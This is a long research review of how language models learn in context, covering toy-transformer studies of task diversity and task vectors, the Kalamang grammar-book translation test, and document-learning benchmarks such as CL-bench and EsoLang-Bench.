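If a model cannot learn a rule that has no prior weight, a model trained on only a finite list of tasks might be unable to learn any others. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task used a set of eight hidden coefficients to turn eight input numbers into one output, with some noise added. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a fixed list of these tasks, then gave them up to 16 examples from tasks not on the list.

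They compared the networks with two ideal methods. One knows the list and assumes that the prompt comes from a task on it. Its estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of the listed ones:

*ŵ* = Σᵢ πᵢ*w*ᵢ, where πᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(*y*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ)² ÷ 2σ²)

The weight πᵢ shrinks as task *i* fits the examples worse, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian form of task retrieval. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that ignores the list and fits coefficients to the examples directly:

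*ŵ* = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ*y*

Here X holds the example inputs, *y* their outputs, and the term σ²I keeps the coefficients from growing too large. Ridge regression is the best possible method when the coefficients are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the retrieval method and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they behaved more like ridge regression. To find the turning point, the researchers gave the networks more training examples of each task without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra examples made a network behave more like the retrieval method, as one would expect. Above the threshold, they made it behave more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as the ideal method. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

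This is surprising because, even above the threshold, a network could have scored better on its training tasks by memorising them. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the result non-Bayesian, but ridge regression is what a Bayesian would do with a prior that covers every possible set of coefficients. The networks behaved as if their prior were broader than their training data justified, so a task missing from the data could still have nonzero weight in that prior. However, they did not have to learn a new kind of function, because every unseen task was still a sum of eight inputs with unfamiliar coefficients.

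When the number of coefficients doubled from 8 to 16, and again to 32, the threshold also roughly doubled each time, while the number of meaningfully different tasks grew exponentially. So a network doesn't need examples from every part of the task space before it can handle all of it.

Azizian and Hasan (2026) argue in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that the distribution of training tasks also matters. Their theory and their experiments on numerical tasks suggest that training data with many extreme or unusual tasks helps a model identify the right task when the test differs from training, but makes the model generalise worse if there is little data overall.

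### Two mechanisms inside the network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that two-layer transformers use separate circuits to recall and to learn, though a network could in principle use the same circuits for both. They trained the transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. A table of these probabilities defines a Markov chain, and they varied the number of chains in training. To predict the next symbol, a network can either recall, by recognising the chain and using its memorised table, or learn, by estimating the probabilities from the sequence in the prompt.

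In networks that memorised, one part of the circuit encoded each pair of neighbouring symbols, and another averaged these codes into a single summary, called a task vector. Later layers used the summary to produce the right table. The researchers tested this by taking the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain, even though the sequence it was processing came from the second.

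Networks that generalised relied on an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier places in the prompt where the current symbol occurred and reads off what came next each time. If the current symbol is C, and A followed C in three of its four earlier appearances, the network gives A a probability of about three-quarters. The circuit works on chains the network has never seen. This is a fairly modest form of learning, closer to looking up symbols and counting them than to working out a procedure.

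Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorise them and never developed the induction head. Networks trained on more chains developed it abruptly. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, a network that trained for long enough would then memorise its chains and lose the ability to handle new ones. Above that number, the ability appeared to be permanent, perhaps because the network could no longer store all the tables.

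The lower threshold seems to depend on which of the two circuits forms faster. When the researchers slowed the growth of the induction head, the number of chains needed for it to appear roughly doubled. When they made memorisation easier by telling the network which chain it was reading, that number rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, some networks recalled and others learned, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Whether a model recalls or learns can therefore depend on the course of its training as well as on its data.

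Something like a task vector also exists in real language models. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, demonstrations of tasks such as finding antonyms or translating words. They copied a model's internal state just before its answer and inserted it into a prompt with no demonstrations. This made the model perform the task for 12 of 14 simple tasks, and states copied after more demonstrations worked better.

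The two exceptions involved counting colours or fruits in a list. Even after 32 demonstrations, the copied state recovered less than half of the accuracy the model achieved with the demonstrations in its prompt. A compact label may be enough to retrieve a skill such as translation, while counting also requires the model to keep track of something as it reads. But the method cannot distinguish recalling a task from learning it, since a newly learned rule could also be represented compactly.

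### When examples suppress what a model knows

On the Bayesian account, examples that fit a known rule should make the model more confident in that rule. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) report something close to the opposite in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*. They wrote 60 problems that require a standard formula from one of five sciences. In one, the model has to work out the room temperature and the rate of cooling from a cooling object's temperature readings, then use Newton's law of cooling to predict when the object will reach a given temperature.

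OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted each problem 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten examples. Each example gave the inputs and the correct output but no working, and was generated by the same formula as the question. A second model classified GPT-5.2's written reasoning as deriving the answer from a formula, fitting a pattern to numbers, or mixing the two. Its classifications matched those of human readers on 96% of a sample of 100.

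| Field | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, ten examples | Derived from a formula, no examples | Derived from a formula, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

In every field, the examples made GPT-5.2 less likely to rely on a formula alone. In one economics problem, it derived the correct quantity of goods sold but estimated the benefit to consumers by interpolating between two of the examples, which gave 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5. A single example lowered accuracy in economics to 76.4%. Three other models, from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, also did worse in economics and better in geoscience with examples.

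"Suppress" is a strong word for this, because most answers still came from a formula. Jang and colleagues attribute the changes in accuracy to the model switching strategies, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the cause. In economics, the answers that still relied purely on a formula also became less accurate, falling from 88.3% to 78.2%, which accounts for about half of the total drop. In geoscience, the formula-based answers improved from 54.1% to 71.6%, which accounts for most of the overall gain. Without examples, the model often recalled the right geoscience formula but applied it with the wrong convention, which the examples could correct. The examples in that field therefore seem to have helped the model apply what it knew, in addition to giving it a way to answer without that knowledge.

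The result still doesn't fit well with a simple Bayesian account. One possible reconciliation is that a column of number pairs looks like a curve-fitting exercise, so the examples lead the model to retrieve the wrong familiar task, as in Lin and Lee's theory. Either way, a tester who adds examples to help a model may get a lower score than its knowledge would allow.

### When training teaches a model to rely on its prompt

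Whether a model recalls or learns also depends on whether useful text was in its context window during training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that a model is less likely to store a fact in its weights if that fact is usually in its context window.

Researchers trained models with 20 to 750 million weights on long books, varying only the length of the passages. At all four model sizes, scores on tests of language understanding and general knowledge improved until passages reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. In a control with the two smallest models, the researchers assembled long passages from unrelated fragments. The models' ability to predict text then hardly changed with passage length, whereas with coherent books it had improved and then worsened. The decline therefore came from the information in the longer passages rather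 than from their length.

In a more direct experiment, they fine-tuned five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, training the finished models further on exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight short documents. For some copies of the models, all eight concerned the question's subject and supported the right answer, while for others none did. The table shows how the copies trained with relevant documents compared with the others, in percentage points.

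| Model size (weights) | Accuracy without documents | Gap between accuracy with helpful and with misleading documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −5.4 | +42.8 |
| 1.7 billion | −3.6 | +25.6 |
| 4 billion | −5.3 | +23.3 |
| 8 billion | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| 14 billion | −6.3 | +18.0 |

Models that had trained with relevant documents made better use of helpful ones, but they were easier to mislead and did worse with no documents. The 8-billion-parameter model's shortfall without documents could be due to chance. The other models may have done worse only because they had always seen eight documents and weren't used to a question on its own. The researchers therefore repeated the test with eight irrelevant documents in the prompt. The models trained with relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower.

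Further fine-tuning of the three smallest models links the effect to particular parts of the network. In some copies, fine-tuning changed only the attention layers, which move information between parts of the text, and in others only the feed-forward layers, which earlier research associates with stored facts. The attention-only copies did better than the feed-forward copies with helpful documents and worse with misleading ones. The gap with misleading documents was 12 points in the 4-billion-weight model.

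The effect depends on the task. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial tasks, more demonstrations in training increased reliance on the prompt for operations on bits and strings of letters, but not for digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. They think the effect appears only when using the prompt is easier than learning the rule. Their fine-tuning set-up also made relying on the prompt unusually effective, because the relevant documents always supported the correct answer. Ordinary training text is less reliable, so the losses could be smaller in practice.

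### How far small models are a guide to large ones

None of the thresholds can be applied to a commercial model. They range from 94 tasks to more than 16,000, and they change with the type of task and the size of the network. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text. They suggest that a moderate threshold may allow language models to solve many tasks quite unlike their training text, but their experiments can't confirm it.

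The effect of size is also unclear. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, a larger network needed more training tasks before it began to generalise. Larger language models, however, were better at learning abstract labels. These results needn't conflict, since the largest language models differ from small ones in the variety of their training data as well as in size. But because of that difference, we can't predict from either result alone what a still larger model will do.

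The theories also describe a model that answers in one step. A reasoning model can instead write down a candidate rule, check it against each demonstration and discard it if it fails. That might let it find a rule that it initially gave almost no weight, although the GPT-4o example shows that step-by-step instructions don't guarantee this.

Evidence from language models is a better guide. GPT-4's shift from ordinary to biased addition follows the pattern that Lin and Lee's theory predicts, and the task vectors in Gemma resemble those in the toy networks. Jang and colleagues tested models that were in wide commercial use. The evidence on training context is less certain, because it covers models with at most 750 million weights when trained from scratch and 14 billion when fine-tuned. It is reasonable to expect that frontier models both recall and learn, and that strong prior knowledge can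 delay learning. Evaluators have to measure separately for each model how much evidence it needs before it abandons a familiar procedure.

Most of this work also presents tasks as input-output pairs, so it does not show how a model learns a rule from a manual that states it explicitly.

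## Do models learn a language from a grammar book?

The best-known claim that a model acquired a skill from one explanatory document concerns Kalamang, a language with about 130 speakers in eastern Indonesia. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Kalamang suits this test because little of it is online. *SIEVE* (2026), which reuses the test, describes the online resources as essentially a single grammar book. A model that translates Kalamang well must therefore get most of what it needs from the prompt.

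The linguist Eline Visser wrote the book, which is about 500 pages long. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, note that its purpose is to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it. It mixes explanations with more than 1,000 translated examples. In this one, which means "The dog has bitten the fish", a gloss gives the meaning or role of each part:

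| Kalamang | bal | se | sor | =at | koraru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | dog | already | fish | (object) | bite |

In one explanatory passage, Visser derives *lenget* ("villager") from *leng* ("village") and adds that *lenget* becomes *lenget=at* when it ends the object of a sentence.

The test has 50 sentences in each direction. Tanzer and colleagues scored translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score depends more on word choice than on grammar. If the reference is "the dog bit the fish", the answer "the fish bit the dog" scores about 75.

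*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original test by Tanzer and colleagues, a model scored 45.8 and a person scored 57.0 on translation into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues gave the models excerpts because the grammar book was too long for models of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can take in a million tokens, later received the whole book and scored 59.1.

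On these figures, the model scored slightly higher than the person, but the comparison is weak. When Shaw and colleagues ran the test with another model, the standard deviation of its scores was about 3 points, more than the gap between Gemini and the human. Aycock and colleagues point out that the person may have learned some Kalamang from the test sentences themselves. The Gemini team also asked this learner, who was not fluent, to rate the model's translations alongside their own. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) summarise the same work as showing that models fell short of the human. That doesn't fit Shaw and colleagues' figures, unless Petty and colleagues meant another measure.

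Whichever came out ahead, the materials helped the model a great deal. But the score doesn't show whether the model learned from Visser's explanations or only from her examples.

### Separating the examples from the explanations

Aycock and colleagues split the grammar book into two parts, one with the translated examples and word pairs and the other with everything else. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, either part or both, and tested it on all 100 sentences in each direction. They scored the translations with chrF++, which counts matching words and word pairs as well as matching character sequences. It would still give "the fish bit the dog" about 78 out of 100 if the correct translation were "the dog bit the fish".

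| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples in a tidier format, with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples lowered the score for translation into English by 0.3 points. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, though the score with the whole book was only 0.7 points higher than with the tidier examples. Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6-point gain to vocabulary, because the explanations contain some words that the examples lack. Across 17 kinds of prompt, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt accounted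 for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English.

The explanations alone doubled the score compared with an empty prompt. But a bare word list did slightly better, so the model may have been picking word meanings out of them, which is closer to looking up words than to learning grammar.

Vocabulary can't explain everything, though. Given the tidier examples without glosses, the model scored only 26.6 when translating into Kalamang. That was 7 points less than with glosses, even though the version without them contained more of the test's words. Glosses give grammatical information, such as which part of a word marks the object, so perhaps the model could use grammar when it was attached to an example. Glosses made no real difference when the model translated from Kalamang.

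Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani, which were probably in the models' training data. The materials barely affected Gemini's Nepali scores. For translation into Guarani, Gemini's score fell from 26.6 to 22.2 with the whole book and to 25.8 with the examples alone.

They also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's examples without the explanations. The training took about an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as the larger Gemini model with the whole book. It scored 28.6 when translating into English, nearly 6 points less than Gemini.

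Two further tasks depended more directly on grammar. In one, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with some words in the wrong order, and in the other it had to gloss sentences. Gemini again did at least as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It glossed 45.4% of word parts correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with only the explanations.

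Grammar did help a little in another form. The researchers replaced Visser's explanations with a standard list of the features of Kalamang and English, such as whether each has definite articles. Together with the examples, the list raised accuracy in spotting the real sentence by up to 3 points and accuracy in glossing by 0.7 points, to 46.1%. The glossing improvement could easily be chance, because the test had only 97 sentences.

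### Other languages and newer models

Later studies mostly agree that examples matter more than explanations. *Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, with combinations of a dictionary, translated sentences and a grammar book. When translating out of English, the model did best without the grammar book in 13 of the languages. The book helped mainly with the least documented languages, but not always. For Kalamang, it raised the score for translation into English from 27.6 to 34.8 but lowered the score for translation out of English from 41.9 to 37.3. The grammar books also contain examples, so even the gains may not have come from the explanations.

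Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on translation into Kalamang. It scored 44.7 when given a grammar book, 56.7 when given translated sentences and 58.2 when given both. The last two scores are too close to tell apart.

They also asked a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri, a Central African language, to translate 102 sentences into it with a dictionary and a full grammar. The linguist scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's examples. This was only one person, but a linguist knows how to read a grammar, so part of the problem may be that reference grammars don't contain enough for anyone to produce a good translation.

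Training a model to use such materials has not changed the pattern much. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a model with four billion weights reference materials for other languages, rewarded it for good translations, and then tested it on Kalamang. Leaving out the grammar passages lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the translated sentences and 8.4 for the dictionary. But each prompt contained only two grammar passages, and a program chose them by matching strings of characters, so they may often have been irrelevant.

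Some researchers now treat old grammars mainly as a source of examples. In *Mobilizing the Archive*, Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026) extracted translated sentences from archival documents on 20 languages. Adding these sentences to prompts raised chrF++ by 15.8 points for translation into the languages and 6.9 points for translation out of them.

### When explanations help

Results differ when a test requires the model to use a rule. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, disguised French and Latin with ciphers that GPT-4o mini could not break, and supplied the dictionary entries for each sentence. Some prompts also included the relevant excerpt from a grammar book, while others included only the examples from that excerpt. The table shows how accurately the model translated into the disguised languages when it reasoned step by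 step. For the types listed, only an exact translation earned full marks, and one with a misplaced adjective earned half.

| What the model had to produce | Dictionary only | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and full excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 0% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Plural nouns with feminine adjectives | 0% | 0% | 3% |
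| Verb forms | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Average of all 14 types | 0% | 1.8% | 9.5% |

Here the explanations clearly contributed something that the examples did not. But the dictionary listed only the masculine form of adjectives, so feminine ones required one more step, which lowered accuracy from 31% to 3%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised average accuracy to 62.9%, almost entirely by improving results on the French-based languages, the only ones in the training data. Accuracy on the Latin-based languages stayed between 0% and 3%.

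GPT-5, a reasoning model, did far better on a simpler version of the task. Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages and gave the model the rules that connect them, but no translated sentences. For example, a rule might put the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and it also did worse on sentences longer than 20 words.

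Differences in word order hardly affected the results. Most errors involved wrong, missing or untranslated words, so GPT-5 could apply an unfamiliar rule but had trouble keeping track of thousands of them. It also failed every time the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, although the underlying rules were the same. Petty and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on performance in this part of translation, since every word had an exact counterpart and the rules were written in formal notation rather than prose.

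For real languages, how the explanation is set out seems to matter. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on translation into English from Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. Every prompt included dictionary entries. Some also listed the grammar rules relevant to the sentence, and others included a guide that applied those rules to it step by step, with blanks for the model to fill in. Another model graded the translations out of 100.

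| Model | Language | Dictionary only | With list of rules | With step-by-step guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Xibe | 55.7 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Chintang | 37.5 | 43.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Xibe | 38.2 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chintang | 30.3 | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Xibe | 44.5 | 28.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Chintang | 34.8 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

The list of rules helped the two larger models somewhat and made the smallest perform worse. The guide usually helped much more, but it also included an expert analysis of how the words in each sentence fit together, so the model didn't have to do the hardest part of the work. When Pei and colleagues trained smaller models to write such analyses themselves, the models reproduced the format but often got the content wrong. One translated a Xibe sentence that means "Cover ears while stealing a bell" as "He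 is robbing small bells at the ear", even though its working included the relevant grammar rules.

Aycock and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for the situation they tested, in which a model receives a whole reference grammar and translates mainly from its examples. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) still cites it as the current position. The finding does not mean that models can't use explanations at all. None of these later studies repeats the split of the Kalamang book with a reasoning model as capable as GPT-5 or with the stronger models released since, so the result may be out of date for them.

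Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. In the tests with invented languages, one wrong ending could make a whole translation count as a failure, whereas most of a chrF++ score comes from getting the words right. But the glossing task also rewarded correct grammar, and Visser's explanations didn't help there. The amount of text may matter more. Marmonier and colleagues supplied a short excerpt they knew was relevant, while Gemini had to find the right rule in about 80,000 words of explanation.

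### From grammar books to manuals

If a model does better with a document than without it, the score doesn't show which part of the document helped. Most of Gemini's improvement came from less than a fifth of the Kalamang book, but a tester who had tried only the whole book could easily have attributed that improvement to the rest.

Learning from examples is also a different ability from learning from explanations. With enough examples, a model can often find one that resembles the question and adapt it. To use an explanation, it has to find the relevant rule, recognise that it applies and combine it with others, possibly without having seen a correct result.

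This matters for technical manuals because they are mostly explanation. Visser's book has more than 1,000 examples, but a manual might describe a procedure with only one or two worked cases, or none. The Kalamang result is therefore weak evidence that a model could learn a procedure from a manual. Also, a partly correct translation can be useful, but a procedure with one wrong step may not work at all.

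It is also not good evidence that a model could not learn from a manual. Visser was writing for linguists, while a manual is for people who want to carry out the task and usually gives the steps in order. A manual may therefore be more like Pei and colleagues' step-by-step guides than their lists of rules. However, those guides had already applied the rules to the sentence in question, and someone who follows a manual has to apply general instructions to their own case. Tests built on invented rulebooks resemble that situation more than translation does.

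## How well do models learn new rules and procedures from documents?

The main test of context learning is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built at Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Tencent. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents that the model receives in its prompt. One context sets out the laws and past cases of a fictional country, and the model has to decide new cases. Another is the documentation for an invented fleet of delivery drones, and the model has to turn an operator's requests into commands. The average prompt is about 10,400 tokens. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

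The specialists used three methods to make the material new to the models. They invented some of it, altered some real material (for instance by changing a scientific definition or a historical event), and took the rest from sources too specialised or too recent to feature much in training data. The last method is less reliable than invention, because a model might well have seen an obscure product manual in training but could not have seen a newly invented legal system. Altered material poses an extra problem, because the model has to set aside the real version, as in the experiments with flipped labels.

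As a check, Dou and colleagues ran a closed-book test, in which a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the contexts. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average when given the contexts, even though all were reasoning models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

| Category | Typical material | Tasks | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | A fictional legal system or new financial product | 663 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
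| Rule system application | A new game, programming language or technical standard | 566 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual or workflow | 471 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data or a simulated environment | 199 | 11.8% | 18.1% |

In the first three categories, the model has to apply knowledge given in the context. In the fourth, it has to work out laws from data or navigate a simulated system.

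Newer models have done only slightly better. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) lists scores of 27.6% for Tencent's Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 as of September 2026. It includes no recent flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best current score could be well above 27.6%. However, the CL-bench tasks are public, and later models may have trained on some of them, which would inflate their scores. Hy4-preview scored 21.5% on a companion test, CL-bench Life, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as replacing orderly reference material with everyday messages and fragmented notes.

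### Why low scores can hide partial learning

These scores understate how much the models learn, because the grading is all or nothing. Each task comes with a list of yes-or-no criteria, or rubrics, with an average of 16.6 per task. GPT-5.1 checks every model's answer against the list, and the task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, report the results both ways:

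| Model | Rubrics passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.4% | 14.1% |

GPT-5.1 passed 80% of the rubrics in domain knowledge, 75% in procedures, 73% in rule systems and 70% in empirical discovery. It solved 23% of the tasks, meaning it passed every rubric in them. If it had an independent 76% chance of passing each rubric, it would solve only about 1% of tasks with 17 rubrics, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks, about 15% of the total, by a single rubric. Allowing one failed rubric per task would raise its score to about 37%.

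Some of those single misses may be grading errors. Human annotators who reviewed 100 graded answers found GPT-5.1's grading more than 90% accurate, but even rare errors add up when a task has many criteria. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an answer met, it would reject about 16% of perfect answers to tasks with 17 criteria.

The 76% rubric pass rate probably overstates how much the models learn. To pass one rubric that Dou and colleagues quote, a model only has to look up a film's production budget in the context. The AllSpark Team, which wrote similar rubrics for its own training data, expected models to pass some of them without the document, such as those about format. The closed-book result for CL-bench doesn't rule out the same problem there, because a model can fail nearly every task and still pass many individual rubrics. To find out how much of the 76% comes from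 the context, a tester would have to compare it with the rubric pass rate without the context.

### What models miss

Gemini 3 Pro partly failed one of the drone tasks, passing two of the four rubrics. The operator wanted an urgent delivery in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that doesn't exist. The model correctly refused to use the command, but the plan it proposed instead left out a mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

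Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers of all ten models by type of error, and many answers had more than one. Depending on the model, 55–66% of these answers ignored something in the context, 60–66% misapplied something in it, and 33–46% broke formatting instructions. The stronger models tended to ignore less of the context but misapplied it about as often as the weaker ones.

Zhong and colleagues offer a more specific diagnosis, distinguishing the content of an answer from the local specifications it has to meet, which are requirements that apply only within the document's own system. Suppose a manual for monitoring events requires an exact warning phrase in the log whenever an ID number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but reports it in its own words gets the content right but fails the specification, so the log is invalid.

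By this classification, 55% of the rubrics test specifications, 23% test content and the rest are ambiguous. Of the rubrics that GPT-5.1 missed in the 281 near-misses, 75% test specifications. Only 23% of the specifications can be inferred from the user's question alone, but nearly all the others can be traced to the context. A model that looks only for passages relevant to the question will therefore overlook many specifications.

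This explains the near-misses better than it explains the failures as a whole. Zhong and colleagues' breakdown implies that GPT-5.1 passed about 77% of the specification rubrics, slightly more than its average for all rubrics. Specifications therefore cause many failures partly because there are many of them, rather than because each is unusually hard to follow.

Models can also find most of these requirements if they look for them first. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the requirements in the context, draft an answer, then check it against the list and fix it. The lists covered 94% of the specification rubrics, which the model never saw. This procedure raised the solving rate to 28.1% for GPT-5.1, 22.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.4% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.1 scored below its starting point when given lists from other tasks, so the improvement wasn't just due to the extra steps. None of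 twelve existing methods for retrieving passages or reviewing answers improved on the ordinary prompt by more than one point.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, achieved a similar gain by having models study the context in advance. One copy of a model wrote practice tasks about the document, another tried to solve them, and the system turned the failures into written notes on the document's rules. With these notes in its prompt, GPT-5.1 improved from 21.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.1's starting score was lower than in the other two studies, so differences of two or three points between papers should not be given much weight. But within each study, the extra work clearly improved scores without new information or changes to the weights. A model's first answer is therefore a poor measure of the most it can learn from a document.

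### Training models to learn from documents

Training can also improve context learning. The AllSpark Team started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights that solved 13.7% of the CL-bench tasks. They altered names and numbers in 3,515 public documents, so that answers would depend on the text, and generated 9,625 questions about them. A much larger model answered the questions, and the team fine-tuned the smaller one on those answers and the reasoning behind them. This raised the smaller model's score to 22.8%. A second stage of training, which rewarded answers that met rubrics, raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the larger model's 23.9%. No human wrote or labelled any of the training examples.

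Some of this gain probably reflects familiarity with the test. The training documents covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject areas, and the second-stage reward used the benchmark's grading instructions. Scores on CL-bench Life rose less, from 8.4% to 13.8%.

But scores also rose on tests with other formats:

| Ability tested | Before training | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
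| Reasoning over long documents (AALCR) | 62.6 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 57.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| Inferring the rule behind a visual puzzle (ARC-AGI-1) | 47.4 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| Recalling facts (SimpleQA) | 20.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

The large gain in following instructions fits Zhong and colleagues' diagnosis, because a model that meets more of a document's requirements will solve more CL-bench tasks even if it doesn't understand the subject any better. The puzzle result suggests that practice with documents can also help a model learn from examples, although most of that benefit disappeared in the second stage.

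The model's recall of facts hardly changed. A developer can therefore make a model much better at using documents without adding to its parametric knowledge, and a test of that knowledge would not detect the improvement.

### Writing programs in an unfamiliar language

Programming gives a clearer measure of whether a model can follow documentation, because a program either produces the right output or doesn't. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on five deliberately strange programming languages. Programs in Whitespace contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, while those in Shakespeare read like a play. The models received full documentation for each language and 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. A solution had to pass six tests.

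The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the five strange languages, no model solved more than 6.2% from the documentation alone. Adding three worked examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best result in any set-up was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could see the output of its programs and revise them up to five times. With documentation alone or with added examples, models solved only problems in the easiest quarter.

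In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, which have the least code online, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs could not run because they broke the rules of the language, even though the prompt explained those rules. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which are somewhat better known, its programs usually followed the syntax but often did the wrong thing. The model may have relied partly on its training data for those two languages.

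A workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't enable genuine learning. That is plausible for these prompts. An earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025), fits this pattern. It tested languages closer to Python, and examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

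A follow-up by the same group makes this conclusion look much less secure. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems in four of the five languages, but let them edit files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker models benefited less. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

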